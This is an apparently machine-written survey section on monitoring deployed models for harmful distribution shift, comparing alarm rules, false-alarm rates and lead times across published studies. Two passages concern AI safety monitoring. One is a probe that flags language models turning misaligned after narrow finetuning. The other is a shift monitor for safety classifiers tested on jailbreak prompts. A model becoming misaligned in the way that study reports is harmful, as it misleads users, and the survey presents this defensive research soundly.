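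## Which shifts deserve an alarm

Suppose the courier firm wins a supermarket contract, and half of its deliveries now go to addresses that were rare in the model's earlier data. The model's predictions are as accurate for these deliveries as for the old ones, but a monitor that ranks novelty scores would still raise an alarm. That alarm is correct if the monitor is meant to detect any change in the inputs, and false if it is meant to detect a loss of accuracy. To interpret a guaranteed average run length (ARL), the operator therefore needs to know which conditions count as unchanged.

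### Large harmless shifts and small harmful ones

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives an example of a large but harmless shift. A classifier separates two classes, and the share of one falls from 70% to 30%. Because the class centres lie four standard deviations apart, the error rate of the best classifier for the old shares rises only from 2.1% to 3.0%. In another example, the centres are two standard deviations apart and the share of one class rises from 25% to 75%. The error rate of the old classifier then doubles, from 12.7% to 26.0%.

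A small shift can also be harmful. Suppose 10% of the firm's predictions are wrong in every district, and a new one-way system then makes every prediction wrong in a district that receives 8% of the deliveries. The addresses and hours stay the same, and so does everything about the other 92% of deliveries, but the overall error rate rises to 17.2%.

For a loss between 0 and 1, a shift that affects a share q of the observations can raise the average loss by at most q. If the district received 4% of the deliveries, the overall error rate could not rise by 5 percentage points, even if every prediction there were wrong. A firm that cares about such a district needs a separate limit for it.

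How severe a shift looks is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then tested it on distorted ones. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag across them did little consistent harm to the network's performance. The consistent harm came from moving the digits within the image, which was arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye.

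### A tolerance or the best rate so far

The risk of a model is its expected loss. Write R_S for the risk on the source distribution, which produced the data used to validate the model, and R_T for the risk after deployment. Podkopaev and Ramdas call a shift harmful if

R_T > R_S + ε,

where ε is a tolerance that the operator chooses in advance. The limit can also be relative, such as a 20% increase in risk, or absolute, such as an accuracy of 80%.

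The Drift Detection Method (DDM) instead measures increases from the lowest error rate so far. The table compares the two references for a source error rate of 10% and a margin of 5 points, ignoring random variation and assuming that the monitor tracks the current error rate.

| Error rate after deployment | Above the source rate by 5 points? | Above the best so far by 5 points? |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, then 17% | Yes | Yes |
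| 10%, improving to 4%, then 12% | No | Yes |
| 18% from the first day | Yes | No |

Comparing against the running best detects the rise from 4% to 12%, which the firm would probably want to investigate even though 12% is acceptable. But it can't detect a model that was never good after deployment. The tolerance defines what is acceptable, so the operator has to choose it and needs labelled source data that represent normal conditions.

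Conformal monitors also lack a fixed reference. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested them on the classifier with overlapping classes, using two slow drifts. The share of one class rose from 10% to 45% in the first drift and from 50% to 85% in the second. The error rate rose by similar amounts, from 9% to 18% in the first and from 19% to 29% in the second. The conformal test martingales behaved similarly under both drifts, although Podkopaev and Ramdas count only the second as harmful. When the harmful distribution was present from the first observation, the martingales did not grow, because the stream was exchangeable.

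### Confidence bounds that separate

Neither R_S nor R_T is known exactly, so Podkopaev and Ramdas compare bounds on them:

1. From labelled source data, compute an upper bound U that is at least R_S with probability 1 − δ_S.
2. After each deployed observation t, compute a lower bound L_t. With probability 1 − δ_T, it never exceeds R_T at any time.
3. Raise an alarm when L_t > U + ε.

When the risk is within the tolerance, an alarm can occur only if at least one bound is wrong. The probability of false alarm (PFA) is therefore at most δ_S + δ_T, however long the monitor runs. The argument requires a bounded loss, because no finite sample can rule out rare losses of unlimited size.

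For the classifier with overlapping classes, a source sample of 1,000 observations puts U about 2.5 points above the estimated risk of 12.7%. With a tolerance of 5 points, L_t has to exceed 20.2%. If the true risk is 26.0%, even a single-check bound would need about 220 observations to get that high. A bound valid at all times is looser, so it would need more.

The uncertainty about the source can also make the monitor miss harmful shifts. A rise of 6 points is harmful by definition, but it leaves the true risk below 20.2%, so the monitor will probably never detect it. Quadrupling the source sample would roughly halve the extra 2.5 points.

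When the deployed distribution keeps changing, the method tests the running risk, the average risk over all deployed observations so far. This average responds slowly after a long quiet period, as DDM's lifetime error rate does. If the risk jumps to 26.0% after 1,000 observations at 12.7%, the average takes about 600 observations after the jump to exceed the tolerance and about 1,300 to exceed 20.2%.

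To detect a late change sooner, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every observation and raising an alarm when any test does. If each test has a probability of false alarm of at most δ, the average run length before a false alarm is at least 1/δ. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another change detector to the same problem and finds that its expected delay depends inversely on how much the risk rises. By design, harmless shifts do not raise an alarm.

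### Average risk and current risk

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current risk instead of the average. Their null hypothesis is that the expected loss, given the past, never exceeds a fixed limit ε. The monitor places a bet of size λ against this hypothesis, and a loss of z multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ(z − ε).

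With a limit of 10% and λ = 2, a wrong prediction multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and a correct one by 0.8. At an error rate of 10% the expected factor is exactly 1, and at any lower rate it is below 1. An alarm at a wealth of 1/δ therefore has a PFA of at most δ, even if the observations depend on each other. At an error rate of 30%, the typical wealth grows by about 16% per observation and reaches 10 after about 15 observations. In practice the monitor computes λ from past losses and sets it to 0 while their average is below the limit.

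The same alarm can be correct under one hypothesis and false under the other. Suppose a shop's model has an error rate of 10% for 1,000 orders and 40% for the next 50, on Cyber Monday. The running risk, which is the average over all 1,050 orders, rises only to 11.4%. If the limit is 15%, an alarm is therefore false for a monitor of average risk but correct for a monitor of current risk.

Timans and colleagues tested their monitor on a program that flags foreign images in a stream. The share of foreign images rose by 5 percentage points every 200 steps, and both the error limit and the permitted PFA were 10%. They ran the monitors for 101 settings of the program, 50 times each. The table shows the average delay, with and without a sliding window of 50 observations, and the share of settings where the rate of false alarms exceeded the permitted 10%.

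| Monitor | Delay, full history | Delay, window of 50 | Settings with too many false alarms, window of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of losses | 408 | 77 | 71% |
| Betting monitor | 563 | 349 | 0% |
| Monitor based on an empirical Bernstein bound | 807 | 833 | 0% |

The plain average makes no allowance for chance, and its false alarms count as negative delays, so the figure of 77 makes it look faster than it is. The monitor with the empirical Bernstein bound is the closest in the table to the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas. The betting monitor was faster than the Bernstein monitor at the same permitted PFA and benefited much more from the window.

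With ten labels per step instead of one, the windowed betting monitor's delay fell from 349 steps to 176, but it used about 1,760 labels during that delay, five times as many as before.

With a one-year window, the betting monitor took 239 steps to raise an alarm on satellite images whose land use changed over several years, and the Bernstein monitor took 329. The guarantee covers each setting separately, so an operator who keeps switching to whichever setting has not yet raised an alarm would need a further correction.

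### Adapting to a change in the inputs

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to keep the speed of conformal monitors while avoiding their alarms about mild changes in the inputs. Their example is a model that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A shift towards younger patients is harmless if the training data included many of them and their risk is easier to predict. But a much older population, or a new microbe that causes especially severe illness in children, could make the predictions unsafe.

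The method runs two martingales. The first ranks only the inputs. When it detects a change, the second starts to weight the earlier scores by how common their inputs have become. If young patients made up half of the earlier data but are now 80% of arrivals, each of their scores gets a weight of 1.6 and each older patient's score gets a weight of 0.4. A run of small errors on young patients then looks ordinary. An alarm from the second martingale means the relation between inputs and labels has changed, or the weights are wrong because the new inputs are too unlike the old ones. If the first martingale has detected nothing, a changed relation is the more likely cause.

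The guarantee requires correct weights. The underlying theorem also requires that each observation not depend on the order of the values before it, though it may depend on which values they were. The paper's first four versions omitted this condition, but the correction does not affect the experiments.

Using US medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of inputs after 500 of 3,000 test observations. The model's prediction intervals still contained at least the intended 90% of the true values. On average over 200 runs, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway, while the weighted one did not. With brightened photographs, the weighted martingale raised no alarm at mild and medium levels but did at the most severe, though that experiment had only five runs.

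They also measured the delay after a change in the relation between inputs and labels. The table compares the weighted martingale with the betting version of Podkopaev and Ramdas's method at zero tolerance, first as single tests with a PFA limit of 1% and then as change detectors with an ARL of 20,000.

| Dataset | Weighted martingale, 1% PFA | Risk test, 1% PFA | Weighted Shiryaev–Roberts, ARL 20,000 | Risk change detector, ARL 20,000 |
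|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The single risk test took three to five times as long to raise an alarm, but most of that gap disappears when the risk monitor can restart its tests. This suggests that much of the delay came from averaging in old observations. However, the restarting version's computing time grows with the square of the stream's length.

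The weighted martingale has no parameter for how much harm to tolerate before raising an alarm. It bets on unusually small scores as well as large ones, so a change that halved the model's errors could also trigger an alarm. Prinster and colleagues treat changes in the relation between inputs and labels as generally harmful, which is a reasonable default, though it doesn't measure risk.

### False alarms across a tolerated region

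An operator who can describe the expected shift precisely may get a faster alarm from a likelihood ratio. In *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections*, Choi (2026) compares a distribution that clearly calls for action with the one at the edge of the tolerance. If the ratio compared the shifted distribution with the original one instead, evidence would also accumulate for shifts within the tolerance.

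In Choi's example, outcomes are normal with a standard deviation of 0.8 and their mean may rise by an amount d, scaled slightly up or down depending on the input. The tolerance is 0.25 and the action point is 0.55. When the true rise is d, the expected factor by which each observation multiplies the evidence is

exp(g²(0.55 − 0.25)(d − 0.25)/0.8²),

where g is the scaling. The factor is at most 1 for every d up to 0.25, so a single threshold limits false alarms over the whole tolerated region. With a limit of 5%, Choi ran 5,000 streams of 200 observations for each rise.

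| True rise d | Streams with an alarm | Median wait, where an alarm came |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.4% | 17.5 |
| 0.25 (tolerance) | 3.9% | 32 |
| 0.35 | 27.1% | 52 |
| 0.45 | 83.0% | 54 |
| 0.55 (action point) | 99.6% | 33 |
| 0.70 | 100% | 19 |

A rise of 0.35 exceeded the tolerance but usually raised no alarm. The evidence grows on average only when the rise is above 0.40, the midpoint between the tolerance and the action point. CUSUM needs a shift of more than half the assumed size for the same reason. Moving the action point closer to the tolerance narrows the gap between the tolerance and the midpoint, but each observation then provides less evidence.

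The guarantee holds only if the real change belongs to the assumed family, here a rise in the mean with the same spread. Choi used the original distribution as the reference and tested monitors on changes outside their assumed families. A monitor for a higher mean raised an alarm on 14.1% of streams when only the variance had grown, nearly three times the 5% limit. A monitor for a larger variance raised one on 61.9% of streams when only the mean had risen. Podkopaev and Ramdas's bounds also control false alarms over the whole tolerated region, for any distribution of a bounded loss.

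### Late and scarce labels

All these measures of harm require labels showing whether predictions were right. If labels arrive 500 observations late, they delay the alarm by at least 500 observations. If the firm checks a random 10% of predictions, collecting 220 labels takes about 2,200 observations. With both the delay and the sampling, detecting a change that requires 220 labels takes about 2,700 observations.

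Neither problem causes extra false alarms if the labelled cases are representative, but when labels arrive late, the cases labelled so far often are not. After the bridge closes, the deliveries that avoid the detour finish first, so the earliest labels make the model look better than it is. The firm can remove this bias by waiting until every delivery in a batch is complete, but this lengthens the delay.

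Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, supplement scarce labels with another model's guesses. Suppose those guesses imply an error rate of 12% on the unlabelled cases and 14% on the labelled ones, where the true rate is 20%. The guesses are 6 points too low on the labelled cases, so the monitor adds 6 points to the 12% and estimates the risk at 18%. This correction makes the estimate right on average even if the guesses are poor. The monitor then puts confidence bounds around the estimate, as Podkopaev and Ramdas do.

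Good guesses make the estimate more precise. With one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step and the best weighting of the guesses, the variance falls by a fraction 0.94ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the true and guessed losses. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance as much as having about 30% more labels would, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it as much as having about four times as many.

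Zhang and colleagues tested the method with these numbers of cases. In an image task with gradually increasing noise, the running risk passed its limit at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a monitor that used only the labelled cases. For a language model that began to receive harder questions at step 200, the risk passed its limit at step 280. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the other at about 530. The guesses shortened the delay by about 20% in the first task and 12% in the second, which is a modest improvement. The image experiment also allowed a generous PFA of 25%.

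In the image task, Zhang and colleagues also ran a monitor that used no labels, and it never raised an alarm. They point out that guarantees for such monitors depend on assumptions about the model's calibration, which are hard to check. A calibrated model is right on 95% of the predictions it makes with 95% confidence, so its error rate can be estimated from its average confidence. A change in the relation between inputs and labels can make this estimate wrong without affecting any of the data the monitor uses.

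Suppose the courier firm's model predicts whether each parcel will be late, with 95% confidence in the city and 70% in the countryside. Deliveries are split equally between the two, so the true error rate and the error rate estimated from the model's confidence are both 17.5%. City deliveries then rise to 80% of the total, while roadworks raise the error rate there from 5% to 30%. The model's inputs don't include the roadworks, so its confidence in the city stays at 95%.

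| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deliveries in the city | 50% | 80% |
| Error rate estimated from confidence | 17.5% | 10% |
| True error rate | 17.5% | 30% |

The estimate improves while the model gets much worse. By Song's theorem, a stricter threshold would not help, because the roadworks do not change the inputs or confidences that the monitor uses. With 50 randomly chosen labels, the firm would expect 15 errors instead of 5. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of 15 or more errors would be less than 1 in 10,000.

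## Early warning and late detection

A monitor can detect a shift promptly and still raise its alarm too late to prevent a failure. The shift begins at the change point ν, the model starts to fail at observation F, and the alarm comes at observation T. The detection delay is T − ν. The lead time is F − T, which is positive if the alarm comes before the failure and negative if it comes after.

Suppose roadworks begin at delivery 1,000 and slow the traffic a little more with each delivery, until the courier model's errors exceed the firm's tolerance at delivery 1,100. An alarm at delivery 1,082 has a detection delay of 82 and a lead time of 18. If a bridge closes at delivery 1,000 instead, the errors exceed the tolerance immediately. An alarm at delivery 1,008 then has a delay of 8, but its lead time is −8. In the roadworks case, the lead time is useful only if the dispatchers can change the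 routes within 18 deliveries.

### Measures to report with lead time

Studies usually average the lead time over only the failures that the monitor caught, so a monitor that misses most failures can still have a long average. A monitor that catches 10% of failures 200 deliveries ahead has four times the average lead time of one that catches 90% of them 50 deliveries ahead, but it is much less useful. An alarm that is always on catches every failure with the longest possible lead time. Lead time therefore means little without the share of failures caught and the false alarm rate.

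Detection rates and lead times also depend on how a study counts alarms. *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment* (2026) counts a failure as detected only if the alarm stays on until the failure occurs, and measures the lead time from the start of that alarm. If an alarm begins 100 hours before a breakdown but lapses briefly, the failure counts as missed. A study that used the first alarm, however brief, would report a lead time of 100 hours.

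Research on epileptic seizures also requires warnings to leave enough time to act. In *An end-to-end seizure prediction approach using long short-term memory network*, a warning is correct only if no seizure occurs during an initial period reserved for intervention and one occurs during the period after it. *A Generative Model to Synthesize EEG Data for Epileptic Seizure Prediction* uses periods of 10 and 30 minutes, so a warning at noon is correct if a seizure starts between 12:10 and 12:40. If the seizure starts at 12:05, the warning counts as a false alarm.

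That paper also calculates how often random warnings would be right, using the exponential formula for the chance of a false alarm within a fixed time. For a 30-minute period, this chance is 10% at 0.2 warnings per hour and 39% at one per hour. A predictor that catches 39% of seizures with one false alarm per hour is therefore no better than random warnings.

### When a lower threshold gives more lead time

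Lowering a threshold makes the alarm earlier, but the alarm is a warning only if the score moves before the model fails. The table compares the slow roadworks with the sudden bridge closure, using a CUSUM designed for a shift of one standard deviation. In the slow case, the mean error rises by 0.01 standard deviations per delivery, and the model fails when the rise reaches one standard deviation. The calculation for this case ignores noise.

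| Margin h | Average run length (ARL) | Lead time, slow rise | Lead time, sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 26 | −4 |
| 5 | 285 | 18 | −8 |
| 10 | 44,031 | 5 | −18 |

With the slow rise, reducing the margin from 10 to 3 gains 21 deliveries of lead time, but the firm then gets a false alarm every 32 deliveries. With the jump, the smaller margin makes the alarm less late, but no margin could give a positive lead time except through a false alarm that happened to come just before the closure.

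Choosing a more suitable score can work better than lowering the threshold. A CUSUM designed for a shift of half a standard deviation, with a margin of 5, has a lead time of about 30 deliveries in the slow case and an ARL of about 1,140. It gives more warning than any monitor in the table and raises far fewer false alarms than the two with the smaller margins. The baseline must not absorb the slow rise, which is a reason to freeze the reference.

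The Drift Detection Method's warning level cannot give a positive lead time by this definition, because its score is the error rate, which rises only once the model makes more errors. Near-records can also fail to give early warning, because they precede a new maximum only if the score passes through the warning band on the way up.

Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, tested when a score can change before a model fails. A model counted as failing when its prediction sets no longer contained the true label 90% of the time, as they should. The models classified graphs (networks of nodes joined by edges) and could recognise one class from either of two patterns, A or B. If A fades first, a model can switch to B and keep making correct predictions. The score measured how much the model still relied on the edges it had used originally, so it could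 change during this switch. A Page–Hinkley detector monitored the score. The table shows results from 30 runs for each kind of change.

| Change | Median lead time, in steps | Runs with a positive lead time |
|---|---|---|
| A's edges gradually disappear | 9 | 70% |
| A's nodes are removed | 13 | 93% |
| A is removed while irrelevant connections grow | 8 | 70% |
| A's edges are rerouted through new nodes | −14 | 7% |
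| A and B collapse together | −1 | 3% |

When both patterns collapsed together, there was no period in which the model could rely on B, so there was no lead time. In the rerouting case, the score changed too late to give a warning. A second score, which measured how the model's reliance was distributed among kinds of edges, did give a warning in that case, but Szandala and Raczkowski added it after seeing the first result.

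The lead time also depended on the model. Before any shift, each model's accuracy was measured with A deleted from the data. Eighteen of the 30 models passed the required 96% accuracy, and their median lead time was 29 steps when A's nodes were removed. For the other 12, the median lead time was −3.5 steps over the three changes with a positive lead in the table.

The main score raised no alarms in 30 runs with a harmless change. It also raised none in 30 runs where a denser background made the prediction sets fail, because the model's reliance on A and B stayed the same. The model's uncertainty gave no lead time at any threshold.

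An accurate monitor may still give no advance warning. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, studied language models during further training on narrow datasets, such as risky financial advice, which can make the models behave badly on unrelated questions. Their monitor uses a model's internal activations to estimate what share of its answers are misaligned, and flags the model when the estimate exceeds 6%. On new datasets, it missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of safe ones.

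In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the monitor flagged the model at or before the checkpoint where the measured share passed 6%. That count combines earlier alarms with simultaneous ones, so it does not establish that the monitor gives advance warning. Even a perfect estimate of the current share would give no advance warning, because it would pass 6% at the same time as the true share. Nghiem and colleagues propose using the monitor, which needs few resources, to decide when to run a more resource-intensive test of the model's behaviour.

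### Warnings of repetition loops

Common measures of accuracy don't account for when an alarm comes. One is the AUROC, the chance that a random failing case scores higher than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of a hospital model that predicts sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions but 0.47 over those made before doctors had recognised the illness.

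De Negri and colleagues evaluated monitors for repetition loops, in which a language model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. For each of 3,630 prompts, they sampled ten responses from Apertus, Llama and Mistral, three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Another language model marked the onset of each loop, its first token (a word or part of a word), and human reviewers checked the marks in the test data. The main monitor was a linear probe, which computes a score at each token from a weighted sum of the model's activations. They trained it to give high scores starting 256 tokens before the onset.

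The evaluation had three steps:

1. On validation data, set the lowest threshold at which no more than a chosen share of healthy responses raises an alarm. This share is the false-alarm budget.
2. Run the monitor on the test responses with this threshold.
3. Compare the first alarm in each looping response with the onset of the loop.

The first step is to calibrate on the maxima of null streams, which here are the healthy responses. Each cell in the next table gives the share of first alarms that came before the onset, then the median timing in tokens. The probes raised an alarm on at least 97% of loops, except on Mistral at the 1% budget, where the share was 89%.

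| Model | Budget 1% | Budget 5% | Budget 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 43%; 38 late | 66%; 172 early | 75%; 253 early |
| Llama | 18%; 250 late | 59%; 137 early | 72%; 368 early |
| Mistral | 8%; 300 late | 26%; 108 late | 38%; 57 late |

On Apertus and Llama, scores tended to rise as the onset approached, so a lower threshold turned many late detections into warnings. On Mistral, the probe flagged tokens at about the same rate until the onset and more often only after it. Even with a 10% budget, the median alarm came after the onset, so De Negri and colleagues recommend using the Mistral probe only for detection.

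Loops are rare, so even a 5% false-alarm budget allows more false alarms than useful warnings. In 1,000 Apertus responses, about 32 would contain a loop, and the probe would warn of 21 of these in advance. It would also raise about 54 false alarms on healthy responses, so only about a quarter of all alarms would be useful warnings.

De Negri and colleagues used random alarms as a chance baseline, flagging every token with the same small probability. At the 5% budget, 25% of random alarms came before the onset for Apertus, 34% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. The probes did better on all three models. Six simple rules based on response length, repeated text or the model's confidence were not much better than random alarms by this measure.

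However, the measure includes only looping responses that had an alarm, and random alarms occurred in only about a third of loops. Of all the loops on Apertus, random alarms gave advance warning of about 8%, one of the repetition rules 27%, and the probe 66%. By this count, the repetition rule warned of more loops than chance, but far fewer than the probe.

AUROC is a poor measure of early warning. The length rule, which flags only the last token of a response that reaches the length limit, had an AUROC of 0.999 on Apertus, but its median alarm came 3,276 tokens after the loop began. Among 27 ways of training a probe, a probe's AUROC rank also only weakly predicted whether it would flag the most tokens just before the loop began.

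Retraining the layers below the probe more than doubled the share of those tokens that the probe flagged, but barely changed how often the first alarm came before the onset. Many of the new flags were in responses that already had an earlier one. Requiring 64 flagged tokens in a row allowed a lower threshold for the same budget, but didn't make the alarms earlier.

The original probes' false-alarm rates fell below 1% on prompts from two sources not used for training or calibration. The share of alarms before the onset also fell, to 46% for Apertus, 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral. These figures are close to those for the 1% budget in the table, which suggests that the old threshold was too strict for the new prompts. Recalibrating it might restore some of the lead time, but De Negri and colleagues did not test this.

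The lead times also depend on how the onset is defined. De Negri and colleagues place it at the start of the first cycle, before any repetition is visible, and a later onset would lengthen every lead. On Apertus and Llama, most loops begin after a healthy response would have ended, so the probes may be responding partly to response length. De Negri and colleagues did not test whether stopping or redirecting a response after a warning prevents the loop.

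### Warnings before a robot fails

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) looks for similar signals in OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. In simulation, covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced the model's success rate from 57% to 17%. Within the failed episodes, the best probe distinguished steps shortly before the failure from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972.

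They set the warning threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from a run with clean images. At that threshold, the probe gave an average of 3.32 warnings per clean episode. The reported figures imply episodes of about 380 steps, so about 19 steps per episode would exceed the threshold by construction. (A warning requires two such steps in a row, and a pause follows it, so there are fewer warnings than high scores.)

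Mahato and Ren counted the warnings on the same run they used to set the threshold, so the study gives no false-alarm rate for new data. Some of the 3.32 warnings may not be false alarms, since 43 of the 100 episodes in the original clean test failed. The probe's training and test episodes also had the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the AUROC does not show how well the probe would predict failures in new episodes.

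The study also reports lead times for episodes with the black rectangle, in which the robot paused during each warning. The table compares the best probe with two weaker monitors.

| Monitor | AUROC with pauses | Lead time, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe | 0.815 | 182 |
| Probe on another layer | 0.557 | 335 |
| Simple difference between failed and successful episodes | 0.572 | 430 |

The two monitors that were only slightly better than chance had the longest lead times. Even the best probe's lead was about nine times as long as the 20-step window it was trained to recognise, so many first warnings were probably false alarms that happened to come before a failure. The recorded failure times may also be too late. Mahato and Ren assigned these times with automatic rules, did not check the times by hand, and used the end of the episode when no rule applied.

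### Updating the threshold only after successes

A threshold set in advance can become unsuitable when conditions change. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot failure monitor that keeps learning. The monitor raises an alarm when the running maximum of its score within an episode exceeds a threshold τ. After each episode, it uses the outcome, success or failure, to refit the last layer of the network that computes the score.

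It changes τ only after a success, because only then can an alarm have been false:

τ ← τ + η(A − α),

where A is 1 if the episode had an alarm and 0 otherwise, α is the target false-alarm rate and η is the step size. With their settings, α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a false alarm raises τ by 0.045 and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. The two balance when one success in ten has a false alarm.

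This gives a guarantee on the false-alarm rate for any score between 0 and 1. After N successes, the total change in τ is η times the difference between the number of false alarms and αN. If τ exceeds 1, no alarms can occur, so τ falls; if τ drops below 0, every episode has an alarm, so τ rises. The total change is therefore at most 1 + η, and the false-alarm rate is within (1 + η)/(ηN) of the target. With η = 0.05, this bound is 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 successes but 21 points after 100, so the guarantee is weak early on. It also does not limit how many failures the monitor misses.

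In simulated tests with changes in lighting, objects, camera position and wear, the overall false-alarm rate was between 8.2% and 8.9%. The next table shows results on the five test suites from episodes 21 to 60 after each change. The frozen monitor used the same threshold rule but never refitted its last layer.

| Monitor | False-alarm rate | Failures flagged by the end of the episode |
|---|---|---|
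| Updated | 9.1–10.0% | 80–97% |
| Frozen | 9.2–10.3% | 39–90% |

The false-alarm rates are similar, so the extra failures caught come from refitting the score. On the suite used to design the method, updating the threshold τ after every episode reduced the false-alarm rate from 8.2% to 0.5%, but also reduced the share of failures flagged from 94.1% to 29.4%. With that rule, correct alarms also raise the threshold, until only 10% of all episodes have an alarm. If about a third of episodes fail, the monitor can then flag at most about 30% of the failures.

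The success-only rule handles compound drift poorly, which in these tests meant the lighting and the objects changed together. The false-alarm rate then rose to between 19% and 37%. Between 45% and 78% of episodes failed under these conditions, so the monitor had few successes it could use to correct its threshold. In a block of 60 episodes with a 77% failure rate, it would get only about 14 updates. The guarantee covers the whole stream, so it allows a high false-alarm rate in one such block if the rate is lower in the rest of the stream.

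The share of failures flagged by the end of an episode includes late alarms. On one suite, a clock alone could flag every failure with a false-alarm rate of 10.1%, because failed episodes always ran to the time limit. Jadhav and colleagues therefore also counted alarms raised in less time than the shortest successful episode of the same task took. On the main test suite, the updated monitor flagged 48% of failures within that time, compared with 39% for the frozen one. They note that even these alarms may come after the robot can no longer recover, so the figures do not show that the monitor gives useful lead time.

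The evidence from real robots is more limited. Jadhav and colleagues replayed 434 recorded runs and found that, after a change of task or model version, refitting raised the average AUROC from 0.536 to 0.656. They had only five runs to calibrate each threshold, too few for a 10% target, so they report no false-alarm rate.

Alarms never stopped the robot in these experiments. If every alarm did stop it, there would be no way to observe which of the stopped episodes would have succeeded. The only observed successes would be episodes without an alarm, so τ would fall by 0.005 after each success until nearly every episode was stopped. Jadhav and colleagues tested how stopping half of the episodes with alarms affects the refitted score, but not how it affects the threshold. An operator who acts on the alarms would have to let some episodes continue after an alarm, or find another way to judge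 whether the stopped ones would have succeeded.

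## Tests of monitors for deployed systems

Testing a monitor requires streams without a change, to count false alarms, and streams that change at a known time, to measure the detection delay. Both results depend on the margin, so one monitor can detect changes sooner than another merely because its margin is smaller.

### Delay at equal false-alarm rates

Suppose a study compares two monitors on normal scores whose mean rises by one standard deviation. One raises an alarm when a single score exceeds a fixed limit, and its average run length (ARL) is 100 when there is no shift. The other is a CUSUM with an ARL of 10,000. Their average delays are 10.8 and 14.8 observations, counting an alarm at the change point as one. The fixed limit looks faster, but its ARL is much shorter, so the table compares the two monitors at equal ARLs.

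| ARL | Delay, fixed limit | Delay, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.8 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 54.6 | 10.3 |
| 10,000 | 306 | 14.8 |

The CUSUM is faster in every row. The fixed limit won the original comparison only because it raised 100 times as many false alarms.

A study should report the detection delay over the whole range of false-alarm rates that operators might choose, because the delay curves of two monitors can cross. At an ARL of 100, the fixed limit takes 1.3 observations to detect a jump of three standard deviations, and a CUSUM designed for a jump of one standard deviation takes about 1.7. At an ARL of 10,000, the fixed limit takes 4.2 and the CUSUM about 3.5.

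The null streams, which contain no drift, should be as long as the monitor will run in practice, because false-alarm rates can change along the stream. The false-alarm rate of the Drift Detection Method (DDM) falls over time, so short null streams would overstate its long-run rate. They would understate the long-run rate of FHDDM, a sliding-window variant of DDM, because its false-alarm rate rises.

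A study also needs enough null streams. With an ARL of 10,000 and a constant chance of a false alarm at each observation, 20 null streams of 1,000 observations would produce no alarms 14% of the time. If n null streams produce no alarms, the chance of a false alarm in each stream could still be as high as about 3/n.

Counting alarms raised before the change as negative delays favors monitors that raise alarms too easily. It is better to exclude those streams from the average delay and report how many were excluded, or to restart the monitor after the false alarm and continue.

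A test also needs a rule for including missed changes in the average detection delay. Suppose monitor A detects only the largest 40% of changes, after 20 observations on average, while monitor B detects all of them, after 50 on average. Averaging over only the detected changes makes A look faster, even if B detects the large changes sooner. If each miss counts as a delay of 200 observations, the full test period, the averages are 128 for A and 50 for B.

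### A windowed monitor for safety classifiers

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a monitor for models that score how likely a prompt is to be harmful. The main monitor compares the latest w scores with the first w scores of the stream. It calculates the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between the two windows' cumulative distributions, and stores no running extreme.

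The 800 test cells combined four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random seeds. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests, requests in mixed languages or jailbreak prompts from public collections. Each cell also had a paired null stream of 500 harmless prompts. A detection counted as validated only if the first alarm came at or after the change and there was no alarm on the paired null stream.

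By this rule, the monitor succeeded in 694 of the 800 cells, or 86.8%. All 800 shifted streams had an alarm at some point, so none of the 106 failures was a missed change. Counting any alarm on a shifted stream as a success would therefore have given a rate of 100%. The alarm came before the change in 68 cells, and the null stream had an alarm in 45. Both counts include the 7 cells that had both faults.

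The average detection delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200, but these delays are not quite comparable because the smaller window also had slightly more false alarms. Delays varied more between classifiers than between window sizes. Paraphrases took 28 to 35 prompts to detect with the two small classifiers, but 70 to 86 with the two built on large language models.

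The null streams were much shorter than streams in real use. Alarms were off for the first 2w prompts of each stream, which left about 160,000 monitored prompts across the 800 null streams. There were 45 false alarms, or about one per 3,600 monitored prompts. At that rate, a service that receives one prompt a second would have a false alarm about every hour. The true false alarm rate may be higher, because every null stream contained the same 500 prompts, as did one of the streams used to set the threshold.

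The false-alarm rate per null stream ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% across classifiers. Leong set each threshold at the 97th percentile of the maxima from only 50 null streams, so one or two maxima lay above it. By the formula for calibration error, the actual rate could easily be 80% above or below the intended 3%, which may explain much of the range.

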